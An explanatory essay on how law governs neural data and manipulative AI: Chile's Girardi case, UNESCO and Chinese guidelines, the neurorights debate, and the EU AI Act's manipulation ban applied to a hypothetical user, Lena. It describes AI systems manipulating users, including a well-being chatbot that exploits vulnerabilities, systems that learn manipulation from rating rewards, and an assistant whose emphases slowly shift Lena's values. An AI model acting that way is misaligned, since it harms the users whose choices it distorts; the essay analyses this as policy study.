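Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) describes the case that made the amendment famous. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought a brain-recording headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. Under his free licence, he couldn't access his own recordings, but Emotiv could keep them and share them for purposes he had never specifically approved. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour in August 2023. The ruling shows that a person can enforce such protection against a foreign company, but it concerned stored recordings, and Girardi did not claim that the headset had changed him.

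Several US states also protect neural data. Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024, and California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything a company infers from other information. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, notes in The Transmitter that definitions differ from state to state. He would regulate brain data by its use rather than its source. The same argument applies to data from outside brain sensors. A year of Lena's messages reveals far more about what she cares about than a headset could, but a neural-data law doesn't cover them.

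International bodies, too, have concentrated on recordings. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 paper on safeguarding and sharing neural data from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. In a report that month on neurotechnology in justice systems, the UN Secretary-General warned that signals from a gaming headset could become evidence in court and called for a ban on coercive uses, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026).

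UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, goes further. A guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions explains that states should guard against manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's reward system, ensure that users can easily opt out, and address the ethical problems of nudging and of environments that respond to neural signals. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes firmer measures, including bans on the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and on enhancement that undermines a person's identity. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, so its effect depends on whether and how each country implements it.

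It also covers other data from which someone could infer mental states. The examples in the commissions' guide are bodily measurements such as eye movements and heart rate, so an assistant that works only with text is probably outside its scope, even though typed messages can reveal a person's mood.

China has issued three sets of ethical guidelines that bear on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). The 2024 guidelines require researchers to explain a study's purpose, methods, risks and benefits, and to let participants withdraw at any time. The July 2025 guidelines add detail on privacy and on weighing risks, and the January 2026 guidelines set standards for reviewing clinical BCI research. If withdrawing means having the implant removed, the right to withdraw doesn't help a participant who no longer wants to give hers up. Zhao and Lin find that none of the three sets deals with such a participant.

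In a September 2026 statement for the Ethics Advice Mechanism, the European Group on Ethics argued that protecting each person's recordings is too narrow, because companies are building systems that collect neural data, reuse it to train models and feed the results back to users. The group calls these systems infrastructures, a term that covers cloud services and business practices as well as devices. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the group's recommendations include protecting inferences drawn from neural data, building public oversight capacity and checking whether existing EU laws are adequate.

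This approach is better suited to addressing value drift, since a company could follow every privacy rule and still run a system that shapes what its users want. But the group's proposals concern systems that interact with neural activity, which ordinary AI assistants don't do. It mentions language models only as a comparison.

### The dispute over neurorights

Some scholars want human rights law to protect the mind explicitly. In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four "neurorights", which Zhao and Lin summarise. Cognitive liberty is the right to decide freely about one's own brain activity. Mental privacy protects people from access to their neural data without consent, and mental integrity protects them from changes to their mental states without consent. Psychological continuity protects a person's sense of self from disruption over time. Cassinadri and Ienca argue that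 removing Patient R's implant violated the rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity.

Critics think existing rights are enough. Zhao and Lin cite Bublitz, who holds that privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. On a panel reported in Digital Watch's *Neurotechnology and privacy*, the legal researcher Petra Zandonella said the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights is enough, and warned that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty. Another panellist, Damien Eke, pointed out that European data protection law doesn't explicitly mention neural data.

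The two sides have moved closer. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* reports that the Neurorights Foundation, once a leading advocate of new human rights, has removed that demand from its website. The foundation's current page on its United Nations work refers to clarifying and interpreting international law. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded research project, similarly recommended defining neurorights within the EU's existing framework, whose charter already guarantees respect for mental integrity. The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) Recommendations to the European Commission* goes further and proposes protecting "identity integrity" as well.

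Psychological continuity is the most doubtful of the four rights because it could block changes that people want. A woman with anorexia may ask for brain stimulation so that she will stop caring about being thin. If the right protected continuity for its own sake, her doctors would have to refuse. If she could waive it, they could go ahead, but then her consent would decide whether the treatment was allowed, and a right to continuity would add little to the right to mental integrity.

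Patient R's case raises the same difficulty. She felt that the implant had made her who she was, so her sense of self changed both when she received it and when she lost it. She wanted the first change and objected to the second. Mental integrity explains the difference because it depends on consent, whereas a right to continuity would count against both changes.

A right to mental integrity could in principle protect Lena too, since she never agreed to care less about her friends. But novels and colleagues also changed her values without her agreement. Courts would need a way to tell which influences violate the right, and the dispute over whether the right is new doesn't provide one.

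### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act doesn't require brain data. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the law, counts ten outright prohibitions in Article 5 and notes that a user's consent doesn't make any of the banned practices lawful. The one most relevant to value drift is Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

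1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

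The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation doesn't require intent. A system may learn to manipulate because people's ratings rewarded it during training. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to promote healthy living that exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if this could foreseeably cause a heart attack and the company took no suitable precautions. It doesn't cover merely incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps against likely serious harm.

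The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. In particular, it argues that authorities may find it hard to judge whether a hidden technique has influenced how someone forms values.

### Lena's assistant under the rules

Suppose Lena lives in the EU. Her assistant has no access to her brain, and nobody designed or trained it to change her priorities.

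The first condition of the AI Act's ban is met, because a company sells the assistant. The second is arguable. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A morning list full of deadlines could have that effect, but Lena knew the list was about work and could have added Ruth to it. The company would probably call any influence incidental.

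The third condition might hold, since an informed decision requires knowing how the system may affect one's behaviour, and Lena didn't know. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have kept her Thursdays, which is difficult for one person because she might have drifted towards work that year even without the assistant.

The ban most likely doesn't apply because Lena's case doesn't meet the fourth condition, harm. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly, but it doesn't list a change in values as a harm. Lena is healthy, earns more and says she is glad. Her case would be stronger if she had become depressed and had nobody to call, but the law would then be responding to her depression rather than to the change in her values.

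A small shift shared by millions of users would also fall short of the ban's threshold for harm. Authorities consider how many people are affected, but the effect on individuals must still be significant in each case. Companies are also less responsible for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. As long as nobody measures value drift, a company can plausibly say it didn't foresee any, so the ban gives it little reason to measure it.

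Other European laws apply to parts of the case. Data protection law requires the company to handle Lena's conversations fairly and to give her a copy of her data if she asks. She could then count how often Ruth came up, but she would need to suspect something first. Consumer law covers commercial decisions, so it might help if a misleading design led her to renew her subscription, but it doesn't cover her decision to cancel dinner.

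So probably no rule forbids what happened to her. A law against changing adults' priorities would also cover friends, churches and books, so the gap isn't simply an oversight. A narrower rule could require companies to test whether long use shifts their users' values, publish the results and let users see what their assistants have emphasised. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026), the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group call for continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reporting and stronger testing of AI deployments that are hard to reverse. A change in someone's values may well be hard to reverse if it also alters how they judge that change, though the statement's abstract doesn't mention values.

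| Safeguard | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and adjustable settings | Side effects of brain stimulation | Changes the patient misses or enjoys, and harm that comes with the benefit |
| Relatives' observations | Changes the patient has not noticed | Disagreement about which changes are bad |
| Support after a trial | Loss of a working implant | Money, if the maker fails |
| Users' if–then rules | Overconfidence and hasty action | Many small choices that never seem important |
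| Developers' conduct rules | Manipulative replies | Unplanned drift over months |
| Chile's constitution and US neural-data laws | Misuse of brain recordings | What people type to an assistant |
| UNESCO's Recommendation | Manipulative or coercive neurotechnology | Not binding, and probably excludes text-only assistants |
| China's guidelines | Risks to participants in BCI research | Participants who want to keep an implant |
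| EU ban on manipulative AI | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Incidental influence, and changed values without other harm |
| Proposed neurorights | Unwanted changes to the mind | No clear line between wrongful and ordinary influence |
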